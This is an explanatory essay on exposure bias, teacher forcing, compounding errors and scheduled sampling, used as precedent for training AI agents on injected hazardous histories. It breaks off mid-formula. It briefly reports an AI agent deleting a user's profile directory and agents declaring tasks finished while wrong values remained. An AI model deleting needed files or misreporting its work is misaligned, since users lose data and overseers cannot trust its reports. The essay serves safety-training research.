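# Exposure bias, teacher forcing and DAgger as precedents for training on forced trajectories

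## What does it mean to train a model on a history it did not produce?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything already in its context. In ordinary use, the model wrote much of that context itself. Training on forced trajectories means starting a model partway through a history it did not write and training it on what it does from there. Developers use the method on AI agents, language models that run commands and edit files as well as write text. They put the agent in the middle of a hazardous task and train it to get out without doing harm.

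Two older fields, sequence modeling and imitation learning, have worked on the same problem. Researchers have trained sequence models on text written by other people since the 1980s, and have argued for about a decade over how this affects a model that must later continue its own text. In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from an expert's examples, then has to cope with situations the expert never got into. Researchers in both fields had to ask what a learner gains from practice in situations it would not reach by itself, and whether what it learns carries over to the situations it does reach. The value of forced histories for safety depends on the answers to the same questions.

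### Next-token prediction and teacher forcing

A model that predicts single tokens also assigns a probability to any whole sequence. The probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the sentence has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Training raises this product for the sequences in the training data. Developers do this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product. The loss is a sum with one term per token, so each position in the text becomes a separate prediction problem.

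In each factor, the tokens to the right of the bar are the *prefix*, the part of a history already in the model's context when it produces its next token or action. The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token or action given a prefix.

Each of those small prediction problems needs a prefix, which can come from the training text or from the model's own earlier guesses. *Teacher forcing* takes it from the training text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows this with a translation into French, "Ils regardent." The model receives a start marker and must predict "Ils". It then receives the start marker and "Ils", and must predict "regardent". If its best guess for the first word was wrong, the loss reflects the error, but the second prediction still starts from "Ils". Ordinary language-model training works in much the same way, using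 the text shifted by one token as the targets. One advantage is speed, since a modern model can score every position of a document in a single pass when all the prefixes are known in advance.

The name "teacher forcing" comes from *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* by Williams and Zipser (1989), a paper on networks that carry a running summary of their past from one step to the next. They describe replacing a unit's actual output with a "teacher signal", the correct value, in the computation that follows, in a passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*. They present the technique as already in frequent use, so they seem to have named it rather than invented it. *Professor Forcing* by Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) explains the "forcing" as the true values keeping the network close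 to the true sequence.

Once the model is in use, nobody can supply the true text, so the model picks a token, adds it to the context and continues from there. Lamb and colleagues call this the *free-running* mode. The model computes probabilities the same way as in training, except that the prefixes now contain tokens it chose itself.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. By their definition, a model has exposure bias if it was trained only on sequences from the data and never on its own predictions. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) had already described the mismatch without naming it, and warned that an early mistake could leave the model in "a part of the state space it has never seen at training time". The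 definition covers only the difference in inputs, and leaves open how much damage that difference does and whether mistakes grow as a model continues from them.

### What an agent's history contains

For a model that only writes text, the prefix is just text, but an agent also changes things outside its context.

A user asks an agent to free 40 gigabytes on a server whose disk is almost full. According to the history in its context, the agent listed the largest directories, found a 60-gigabyte archive of the company database, and searched the other drive for a second copy without finding one. In the latest message, the agent concludes that the archive is the quickest thing to remove and says it will delete it. A developer wrote this history and put it in the context, and the agent's current policy produced none of it. The agent has not yet deleted the archive, so it can still issue the command,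 look for something less valuable to clear, or stop and ask the user.

The scenario is plausible. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a request to free disk space as a standard example of a harmless instruction that can lead an agent to delete files the user still needs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a very similar real accident, in which the agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup.

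The prefix in the disk example has three parts:

- the model's turns, meaning its reasoning, its messages and the commands it issued
- the tool results that came back, such as the directory listing
- the real state of the environment: the files on the disk and the programs running on the machine

The context holds the model's turns and the tool results. The machine's state is outside the context, and the agent can observe it only through tool calls. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of model outputs, tool results and environment states, and a *rollout* is a trajectory produced by running the policy.

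*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines this exactly, in order to resume an agent's training run after a crash. Its "consistent prefix" is the logged context together with the file system and the state of the running programs, all captured at the same boundary between actions. A text log records only the context, a snapshot of the files omits the running programs, and a saved image of the programs omits the files. Version control recovers only part of the file state, because agents also install packages and leave behind uncommitted files.

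A developer who injects a history therefore has to decide whether to change the machine to match it. The easy option is to paste in the text and leave the environment as it was. In the disk example, the context would then mention a 60-gigabyte archive that doesn't exist. This does no harm if training stops at the agent's next message. But if the agent goes on to check the archive's date, the tool returns a file-not-found error, and the agent is in a stranger situation than the one the developer meant to train on.

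The other option is to make the history true by recreating the state it describes. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. It replays the saved actions in the environment until the intended state is restored, and then the agent takes over. Because the same clicks do not always have the same effect, it runs each saved sequence several times, keeps only those that succeed every time, and uses a second model to confirm that the state matches the record. A matching screenshot would not be enough, because a hidden configuration file can differ while the screen looks identical. *AgentRewind* (2026) instead restores the agent's context and the controlled environment together from one checkpoint.

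Some replay systems fall between the two. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a procedure that restarts a multi-agent system, intercepts its calls and returns the recorded results up to a chosen point, after which everything runs live. This rebuilds the context faithfully, but replaying the result of a deletion doesn't delete the file, so any effects on files need to be handled separately.

### Own and injected prefixes

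An *own prefix*, also called on-policy, is one that the current policy produced by acting and receiving the environment's real replies. An *injected prefix*, also called off-policy or a prefill, is one that another model, a person or an editing procedure wrote, and that a developer places in the context as if the policy had produced it. The difference lies in who produced the prefix, not in its wording. The same disk-cleaning history could be an own prefix for a careless model and an injected one for a careful model that would never have chosen the archive.

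The main reason to inject a history is that the dangerous moment rarely occurs otherwise. Reinforcement learning lets a policy act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and makes well-scored behaviour more likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version for language models, the policy produces several rollouts for the same prompt, and the update favours those that scored above the group's average. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 500 ordinary rollouts of the disk task reaches the point of settling on the only backup. A group of 16 rollouts then contains such a case about 3 percent of the time, and nearly always just one, so GRPO can rarely compare pressing on with drawing back. If all 16 rollouts start from the injected history, each one provides evidence about that choice.

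Dong and colleagues point out that acting without a check usually succeeds and takes less effort, so a policy that maximises average reward learns to skip the check. They write, "The safety signal is rare and averaged away." Under their remedy, the policy still produces its own history. They make hazards more common in the training environment, correct for this by reweighting the rollouts, and let the worst outcomes dominate each update. Injection instead changes where the episode begins. This idea also appears outside safety research. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) proposes starting episodes more often in states where many of the available actions end the episode, on the grounds that such states need more exploration.

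Another motive for training on injected prefixes is to prepare a model for prefixes that other people write after its release. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, note that many open models and commercial interfaces let a user write the opening of the model's reasoning. The mismatch matters less for this purpose, because injected prefixes are a fair sample of those that a model exposed in this way will sometimes have to continue.

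A history that a developer injects, such as one containing an accident on a server, may not be one that the policy would reach by itself. Let q be the distribution of injected histories and d the distribution of histories that the policy reaches by itself. Training improves the policy's next action on average over q, but users experience the average over d. If the policy improves on histories that are common under q and nearly absent under d, the improvement is real, but it doesn't by itself show whether the policy has improved on other histories.

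### Four choices that separate the methods

Methods that train on given histories differ mainly in who wrote the prefix, where the training target comes from, whether the loss also covers the prefix, and whether the prefixes change as the policy changes.

A forced starting point can come from another model or from the policy itself, and two recent methods for reasoning models illustrate the difference. Both work on the text that a model writes before its answer, so there is no machine state to rebuild. Peng and colleagues use flawed reasoning from other models, taking it from a weakly safety-trained model for harmful requests and an overcautious one for harmless requests. The policy must override the bad start to earn a reward. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own reasoning instead. A monitoring model labels the reasoning token by token, the procedure cuts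 it at the first unsafe point, and the policy later restarts from the cut.

| Method | Author of the prefix | Source of the target | Loss on the prefix? | Prefixes renewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Whoever wrote the training text | Original data | Yes | No |
| Scheduled sampling (Bengio and colleagues) | Training text and policy, mixed | Original data | Yes, against the original tokens | Yes |
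| RECAP (Peng and colleagues) | Other models | Reward | No | No |
| Self-ReSET (Zhang and colleagues) | The policy | Reward | No | Yes |

The source of the target matters most when the prefix contains a mistake. A target from the original data is whatever came next in the record, which can be wrong for the new prefix. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a reference sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has so far written "I took a walk", a method that mixes in the model's own words but keeps the original targets will train it to write "walk" again. The danger is greater in the disk example, because if the history comes from a real log in which the agent went ahead, the original continuation is the deletion. An *expert*, meaning a person, planner or stronger model that supplies the right action for a given state, avoids this by responding to the learner's actual situation. DAgger,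 an imitation-learning algorithm, relies on such an expert. Training with a reward doesn't require anyone to write the right action, but the policy has to produce a good continuation by chance before there is anything to reinforce. Peng and colleagues therefore discard prompts for which every rollout fails, along with those for which every rollout does well.

What the model learns about the mistake depends on whether the loss covers the prefix. Suppose a developer trains by imitation on the whole disk-cleaning history plus a good ending, in which the agent thinks again and asks the user. The loss then has two terms, one for the history and one for the ending given the history. Minimising the first term makes the model more likely to decide to delete the only backup. The usual fix is to compute the loss only on tokens after the prefix, as Peng and colleagues do. But when an ordinary rollout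 ends badly, the update also makes the decision that led to the danger less likely. A loss that starts after an injected prefix doesn't directly correct that decision. The agent practises recovering from the mistake, but training can affect how often it makes the mistake only indirectly.

A policy's own prefixes need renewing because the policy changes as it trains. After enough updates it may no longer decide to delete backups, and a stored history of it doing so is then, in effect, another model's work. Without new prefixes, the policy also gets no practice with its new mistakes. Zhang and colleagues keep their unsafe prefixes in a store of limited size, adding new ones during training and discarding the oldest. This is fairly easy for reasoning text, but an agent that works on real files also needs a matching machine state for every new prefix. That extra work makes a fixed set of injected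 histories tempting, even to a developer who knows it will become outdated.

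## Do errors grow when a model runs on its own outputs?

A policy trained on histories produced by others will eventually make a mistake, which then becomes part of its prefix. If the policy performs as well from that prefix as from a clean one, mistakes increase only in proportion to the length of the task. If one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, they increase faster than that, which researchers call *compounding errors*. The more errors compound, the further the policy's own histories drift from its training data, and the more it could gain from practice in recovery.

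### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much errors can compound in *behaviour cloning*, in which a learner trains to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Suppose a task has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the expert's states. When the learner acts alone, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²e.

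The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state:

1. Let eₜ be the learner's error rate on the states that the expert reaches at step t. These rates average e over the T steps, so they add up to Te.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ.
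3. After that mistake, the learner may be in states that the expert never visited, and its error rate on the expert's states tells us nothing about how it will behave there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which is at most T in total.
4. The expected extra cost is then at most e₁T + e₂T + … + e_T T = T × Te = T²e.

The bound grows with the square of the task length T because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps that can go wrong after it. If the errors are spread evenly and we count the remaining steps exactly, the total is eT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. The total cannot exceed T for any policy, so the bound is informative only when e is below 1/T.

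Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that sequence prediction can go this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the formula for that example, and a simple task reproduces it. In this task, every symbol in a sequence of As and Bs is the same as the one before. The learner copies the previous symbol, but with probability e it writes the other one by mistake. Under teacher forcing the previous symbol is always correct, so the expected number of mistakes over T symbols is Te. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number is 0.1, and about nine in ten test sequences contain no mistakes.

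In free running, the learner copies its own last symbol. After one slip, every later symbol is wrong, although the learner is copying faithfully, until a second slip happens to put it right again. A symbol is wrong whenever the number of slips so far is odd, which at step t has probability (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵗ)/2. Adding this up over T steps gives

expected mistakes = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4e) + 1/2

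With the same e and T, the result is about 4.7 mistakes, 47 times as many as under teacher forcing. Doubling the length to 200 steps nearly quadruples the mistakes, to about 17.7.

In this example, the learner's slip rate stays at 1 in 1,000, and mistakes accumulate only because each symbol carries forward the errors before it. Errors can also grow if a mistake raises the slip rate itself. The bound covers both cases, but experiments on language models often measure only one.

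The example is also a worst case, because copying a symbol gives the learner no sign that it has gone wrong. Most tasks make recovery easier. Suppose a learner that has gone off course has a 10 percent chance of recovering at each step. A slip then leads to about 10 wrong symbols instead of about 50, and a run of 100 steps contains at most 1 wrong symbol on average. On long tasks, the total number of errors grows in proportion to T rather than T². The effect of a slip also depends on the task's *recoverability*, meaning how little harm one wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Later researchers have also revised the bound.

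### Early measurements on language models

In theory, the total error can range from Te, if mistakes do not compound, to T²e, if each one leads to errors for the rest of the run. Between 2019 and 2022, two groups measured where small language models fall in this range and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that if exposure bias does harm, a model should write better after a prefix from real text than after one it wrote itself. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 more tokens from either the real article or the model. The model then wrote another 20 tokens.

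He et al. scored the results with several automatic measures, including BLEU, which counts short word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. True prefixes improved the scores by at most about 1 percent. The gap did not widen with longer prefixes, even at 80 or 100 tokens.

Scores of this kind don't measure whether a continuation fits its prefix, so they also compared the model's probabilities for the next word with the correct ones. The correct probabilities for Wikipedia are unknown, so they treated the 16-layer model's probabilities as correct and trained a 4-layer model on text that the larger model had written. The small model's probabilities were up to about 3 percent further from the correct ones after its own prefixes than after true ones, again with no upward trend. Human raters found a gap of about 1 percent in quality and 3 percent in consistency with the prefix. Some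 of the consistency gap probably arose because the model's prefixes were worse than the real ones.

A flat result like this could mean that the measures are insensitive. To check, He and colleagues shuffled the words of the true prefixes. The small model's distance from the truth rose by almost 90 percent, so the measure does respond to bad prefixes, and the model's own prefixes did much less damage. They then scored the text further on from a shuffled prefix and found that the damage shrank as the model wrote more. They call this *self-recovery*, and it corresponds to the 10 percent chance of getting back on course in the example above.

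Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured the error that builds up over a whole text. They first showed that teacher forcing is equivalent to behaviour cloning, with the prefix as the state, the next token as the action, and the source of the training text as the expert, so the bounds from imitation learning also apply to language models. They then had the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia served as the expert. They defined the error at each token as the gap between the model's probabilities and the expert's, given the text so far.

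Without compounding, the total would have grown in proportion to length. It grew faster, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. The excess depended heavily on how they picked each token from the model's probabilities:

| Way of picking tokens | Extra error from compounding | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token (greedy) | 61% | 0.90 |
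| Search for the most probable continuation (beam search) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Random sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with more randomness (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

"Near-quadratic" describes the shape of the curve, but the amounts are modest. An excess of 61 percent makes the total error 1.6 times what it would be without compounding, compared with 512 times in the worst case at 512 tokens. The repetition is more striking, and one greedy continuation about a naval blockade was little more than the same sentence repeated.

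Their explanation of why the usual measure misses all this still applies. *Perplexity*, the standard score for a language model, is the exponential of its average loss per token on text that it did not train on. Every prefix in that calculation comes from the real text, so perplexity measures e, not what happens after the model's own mistakes. In their data, the logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on true prefixes, but at only 0.40 with the error per token in free running. The table also shows this, since all its rows come from one model with one perplexity. An agent's score on an expert's histories likewise doesn't measure what happens after the agent's own mistakes.

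Both sets of results can be true, partly because the two groups tested different lengths. If the 39 percent excess for random sampling grew steadily over 512 tokens, it would be about 8 percent at 100 tokens, close to what He and colleagues found. They also sampled at random in their main experiments, while the largest effects in the table come from the two methods that tend to get stuck in loops.

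The measures also differ, because He et al. used distances with a maximum value, which limits how much a completely derailed text can add. The error in Arora et al.'s experiment has no maximum, so a few derailed texts can raise the average a lot. Arora et al.'s stand-in expert is a weak point because it is also a language model trained by teacher forcing. When it scores a text that has degenerated into repetition, it is as far from its training data as the model under test, so some of the measured error may be the expert's own.

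The two studies suggest that small language models usually recovered from their errors but sometimes got stuck, and that the decoding method affected how often they got stuck. Both studies are dated, since their models had a tiny fraction of the parameters of current ones and wrote encyclopedia prose without tools or a goal.

### Mistakes left in the context

Current models stay coherent for far longer than 512 tokens, and researchers now look for compounding errors in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) begins with a simple model in which each step succeeds independently with probability p and one failure fails the whole task. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, which falls to one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

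They then tested whether p stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The context contained a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models were near perfect on the first turn. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this part of the study, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

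The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This measure excludes inherited errors of the kind Kääriäinen described, so the fall in accuracy means the model made new errors more often as the task went on.

This could have happened because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Larger models are better at handling long contexts, and after an error-free history the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this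 *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt, since more errors are a likely continuation of a record full of errors.

Despite the name "self-conditioning", the histories in this experiment were injected, and a model's own errors may follow a different pattern, for example by clustering on hard items. The experiment shows that errors in the context cause further errors, but it does not establish that a model's own errors do so to the same degree. Sinha and colleagues offer some support for that further claim from records of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 48 percent of failures on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 20 percent on GAIA (general assistant tasks). They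 acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after an error-free one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task more than to produce a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may reason about each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without reasoning, but telling models to check their previous answers did not reliably help.

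Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks within a single turn. At an 80 percent accuracy threshold, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Large models that had to answer without reasoning could not add up more than six.

Reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and code, with one or two wrong solutions already in the context. The wrong solutions came from the strongest open models in the study, and the researchers told the models to check each one before solving the problem. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percent. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 52 to 18 percent on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

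The strongest models lost much less. On the same problems, GPT-5 went from 89 to 88 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. On the 2025 competition, GPT-5 lost about 6 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro about 4. These tests used only 10 and 13 problems, so differences of a few points don't mean much, but the small open models clearly lost more.

Cheng and colleagues also told the models that the solution in the context was wrong, but most of the drop in performance remained. In a number puzzle where they could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts still resembled the wrong solution more than attempts made from scratch did. When the models had themselves recognised the mistake, Nvidia's Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with a clean start. A model can therefore notice an error and still follow it. This matters for safety because models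 can also follow unsafe reasoning that someone has injected.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B answered a question and was then repeatedly given its latest answer to revise. Its accuracy gradually fell over the rounds. When the model instead answered many times independently and the majority answer counted, accuracy rose.

*Contextual Drag* and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* probably reach different conclusions about reasoning models because they test different tasks. A model adding numbers can ignore its old totals and work from the list. When a model is given a draft solution, however, it has been told to read the draft, which is about the same problem it has to solve. An agent is usually in the second situation, because its history is its main source of information about which files it has changed and what remains to be done.

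An earlier error doesn't have to be plausible for a model to repeat it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions wrongly, more than 75 percent of the wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context, even when the experimenters had picked the mistakes at random. Some of this repetition is due to chance, since with four options a wrong answer will match a single planted mistake a third of the time, and more often if there are several.

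### Mistakes over long agent tasks

Agents make many mistakes that could lead to further errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that the small open model Qwen3-8B made at least one explicit error in 79 percent of its runs on one tool-use benchmark and in 96 percent on another. It is harder to tell whether such errors compound than it is in the adding task, because the steps of a real task differ in difficulty.

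*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but so would a task whose last steps were harder.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares success on short and long tasks with the pᵗ formula. Qwen3 30B completed 76 percent of the short tasks. If errors were independent, it should have completed 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22 percent. The paper attributes the gap to agents persisting in their errors. The Qwen3 result doesn't convince me that errors compound in general, because the average for all ten models in the study fell only from 76 to 51 percent, and independent errors would have lowered it to roughly 34. Persistence is also an odd explanation for the Qwen3 result, since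 a run that has already failed cannot fail again. It explains the result only if early errors cause failures later in the task.

Other evidence seems to suggest the opposite. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises an agent's ability by the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In 2025 Toby Ord observed that a constant failure rate per minute fits METR's data well. He withdrew the idea in 2026 because later analyses suggested that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on.

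*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data of this kind cannot settle the question, because they mix changes within a task with differences between tasks. Suppose that 50 percent of the remaining runs fail every hour on half of all tasks, and 10 percent fail every hour on the other half. In the first hour, 30 percent of all runs fail. Most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so only 24 percent of them fail in the second hour, although no task has become easier. A falling overall failure rate is therefore compatible with a constant or even rising rate within each task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open problem.

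Averages over whole runs also don't show what an agent does after a particular mistake. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looks at pairs of errors in the same run, where the agent had recovered from the earlier one by itself. The agent recovered from 57 percent of the later errors overall, 76 percent of those of the same type as the earlier error, and 48 percent of those of a different type. A history that contains a mistake and its repair may therefore help an agent, unlike one that contains only mistakes. But the agent may also have recovered both times because some types of error are easy to repair.

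An agent's mistakes can change its environment as well as its context. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that removing errors from the context could help, and in their adding task the context was the only place errors remained. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a task where errors also remained in the environment. They took 319 runs of a planning task in which an agent had saved a wrong value, restored the exact state of the environment, and had another model carry on from there. They scored the new model on the next few values that still needed to be set correctly.

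When they added a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, the new model got 66 percent right, compared with 51 percent after a neutral note of the same length. In another version, they rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value in the first place, while the environment still held the wrong one. The score fell from 50 percent with the original history to 44 percent. Both versions gave the new model the correct value, but the rewritten history also falsely indicated that the work was done, which is a plausible reason for the fall.

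A second experiment, on everyday computer tasks, also varied the environment. The agent had just written something to a database, and its history contained a message that the write had either succeeded or failed. The success message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45 to 28 percent when the write had not taken effect, and raised it from 38 to 49 percent when it had. The agent did better when its history matched the environment, whether or not the history contained a failure. A developer who pastes an injected history into an unchanged environment creates the same kind of mismatch.

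Such mismatches also arise when no one intervenes. The planning runs came from a larger set of undisturbed runs by two recent models. The models declared the task finished in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of these the environment contained a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully saved. An agent in that position has little evidence in its context that anything needs repair, so practice on injected histories with obvious mistakes may not help it much.

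## What happened when sequence models were trained on their own outputs?

If a model makes more mistakes once its context contains mistakes, training it on such contexts might help. Researchers tried this on sequence models years before anyone built language-model agents. Scheduled sampling puts some of the model's own words into the prefix during training but keeps the original text as the target. Professor forcing has the model generate text freely and trains the network to behave internally as it does on real text.

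### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues mixed teacher forcing and free running by flipping a biased coin for each word. For a photo with the caption "A man rides a horse", one training pass goes like this:

1. The model receives the photo and gives a probability to each possible first word. The loss depends on the probability it gave to "A".
2. The procedure flips a coin that comes up heads with probability ε. On heads, the true word "A" goes into the prefix. On tails, the model's own choice goes in, which is either its most probable word or a random draw from its probabilities.
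3. The model predicts the second word from this prefix. The loss depends on the probability it gave to "man", whatever the prefix now contains.
4. The procedure flips the coin again for the second word, and so on to the end of the caption.

An untrained model's choices are close to random, and a prefix full of random words teaches it little. Training therefore starts with ε near 1, which is almost teacher forcing, and lowers it over time. The paper describes three schedules, in which i counts the training batches so far and k and c are constants that set the pace:

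- linear: ε = k − c × i, down to a chosen minimum
- exponential: ε = kⁱ, with k below 1
- inverse sigmoid: ε = k / (k + e^(i/k)), with k at least 1

With the inverse sigmoid, ε stays near 1 for a while and then drops quickly. With k = 1,000, for example, ε is 0.87 after 5,000 batches, 0.5 after about 6,900 and 0.04 after 10,000.

The update treats the words in the prefix as fixed. It can teach the model to continue better from a bad word, but it does not trace a later error back to the choice that caused it. Bengio and colleagues left that problem for future work.

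The captioning model was a recurrent network trained on 75,000 MSCOCO photos, each with five human captions, and tested on 5,000 others. BLEU-4 and CIDEr both measure how much a generated caption overlaps with the human ones.

| What went into the prefix | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| True words (teacher forcing) | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| True words, with dropout | 28.1 | 87.0 |
| True words and the model's own (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
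| True words and random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Only the model's own words | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling, which randomly chooses at each word whether to feed the model the correct previous word or its own prediction, raised BLEU-4 by 1.8 points, and an entry that used it won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Training only on the model's own words gave far worse captions than teacher forcing. Choosing once per caption instead of once per word was about as bad, probably because consecutive errors build on each other early in training.

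Because a coin flip decides whether each word comes from the human text or the model, long stretches of the model's own text are rare. When ε is 0.5, only about 1 in 1,000 ten-word prefixes consists entirely of the model's words. Much of the training therefore uses mixtures of human and model text, which the model never has to continue in actual use.

### Random words also helped

The row for random words comes from a control experiment in which, on tails, the procedure put in a word drawn uniformly from the 8,857-word vocabulary instead of the model's own choice. The model would hardly ever make such a mistake itself, so this is about the simplest possible form of training on injected mistakes. It still gained 0.4 points on BLEU-4 and 1.4 on CIDEr, compared with 1.8 and 2.6 when the procedure used the model's own choices.

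Between a fifth and a half of the improvement, depending on the measure, did not require the model's own mistakes. Unreliable prefixes of any kind probably make a model rely less on the previous word and more on the photo. General protection against overfitting seems a less likely explanation, because dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, lowered both scores. The rest of the gain suggests that the model learned something from its own mistakes that it could not learn from random words. The exact shares deserve little weight, because the paper doesn't show how much captioning scores vary between training runs.

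The control may also understate what injected mistakes can do. A word drawn from the whole vocabulary usually makes no sense in context. A mistake copied from a similar model would be much more like the trained model's own mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues also tested scheduled sampling on parsing, in which the model reads a sentence and writes out its grammatical tree as a string of symbols. They measured agreement with the correct tree by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100. Scheduled sampling raised the score from 86.5 to 88.1, and from 87.0 to 88.7 when both models used dropout.

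Exposure bias should have mattered little in parsing. Most sentences have just one correct tree, and the model's perplexity was only 1.1, compared with 7 for captions, so it made few errors that could lead to others. With only 40,000 training sentences, overfitting was a serious problem, and the researchers could not tell whether scheduled sampling had reduced overfitting or the mismatch between training and use. They report no random-word control for this task.

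Later results on text were mixed. Teutsch and Mäder note in *Flipped Classroom* (2022) that when Mihaylova and Martins adapted scheduled sampling to transformers, it helped on only one of the two translation tasks they tried.

### A target that no longer fits the prefix

In step 3 above, the target stays the same whatever word has gone into the prefix. Often this does no harm. If the model has written "A woman" where the caption has "A man", "rides" is still a good next word. But a fixed target can produce nonsense, as in Ranzato and colleagues' example of the repeated "walk".

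Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it leads to the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data and a model that could represent the true ones exactly.

A language with only two strings, AA and BB, shows how this happens. Suppose that both are equally common, that ε stays at 0.5, and that the model has learned to start with A half the time. Out of 800 training strings, the coin comes up heads for about 400 and tails for about 400:

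- On heads, the true first letter stays in the prefix. It is A about 200 times, and the next target is then always A.
- On tails, the model chooses the first letter. It also chooses A about 200 times, but without regard to the true string. The next target is A in about 100 of these cases and B in the other 100.

After the prefix A, the training target was A 300 times and B 100 times, so the model minimizes its loss by giving B a probability of one quarter. By symmetry, it should give A the same probability after B. In free running, the trained model therefore writes AB or BA a quarter of the time, although neither string exists in the language. With enough data, a model trained by teacher forcing would never write them.

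For other values of ε, the share of mismatched strings is (1 − ε)/2, which rises as the schedule lowers ε and reaches one half at ε = 0. Scheduled sampling would spoil even a model that had learned the language perfectly. Such a model assigns zero probability to B after A, so its loss when B does follow A is infinite.

The proof covers all two-symbol strings. It uses the KL divergence, written KL[P ‖ Q], which measures how far a model's probabilities Q are from the true probabilities P and is zero only when they are equal. For strings x₁x₂, scheduled sampling minimises

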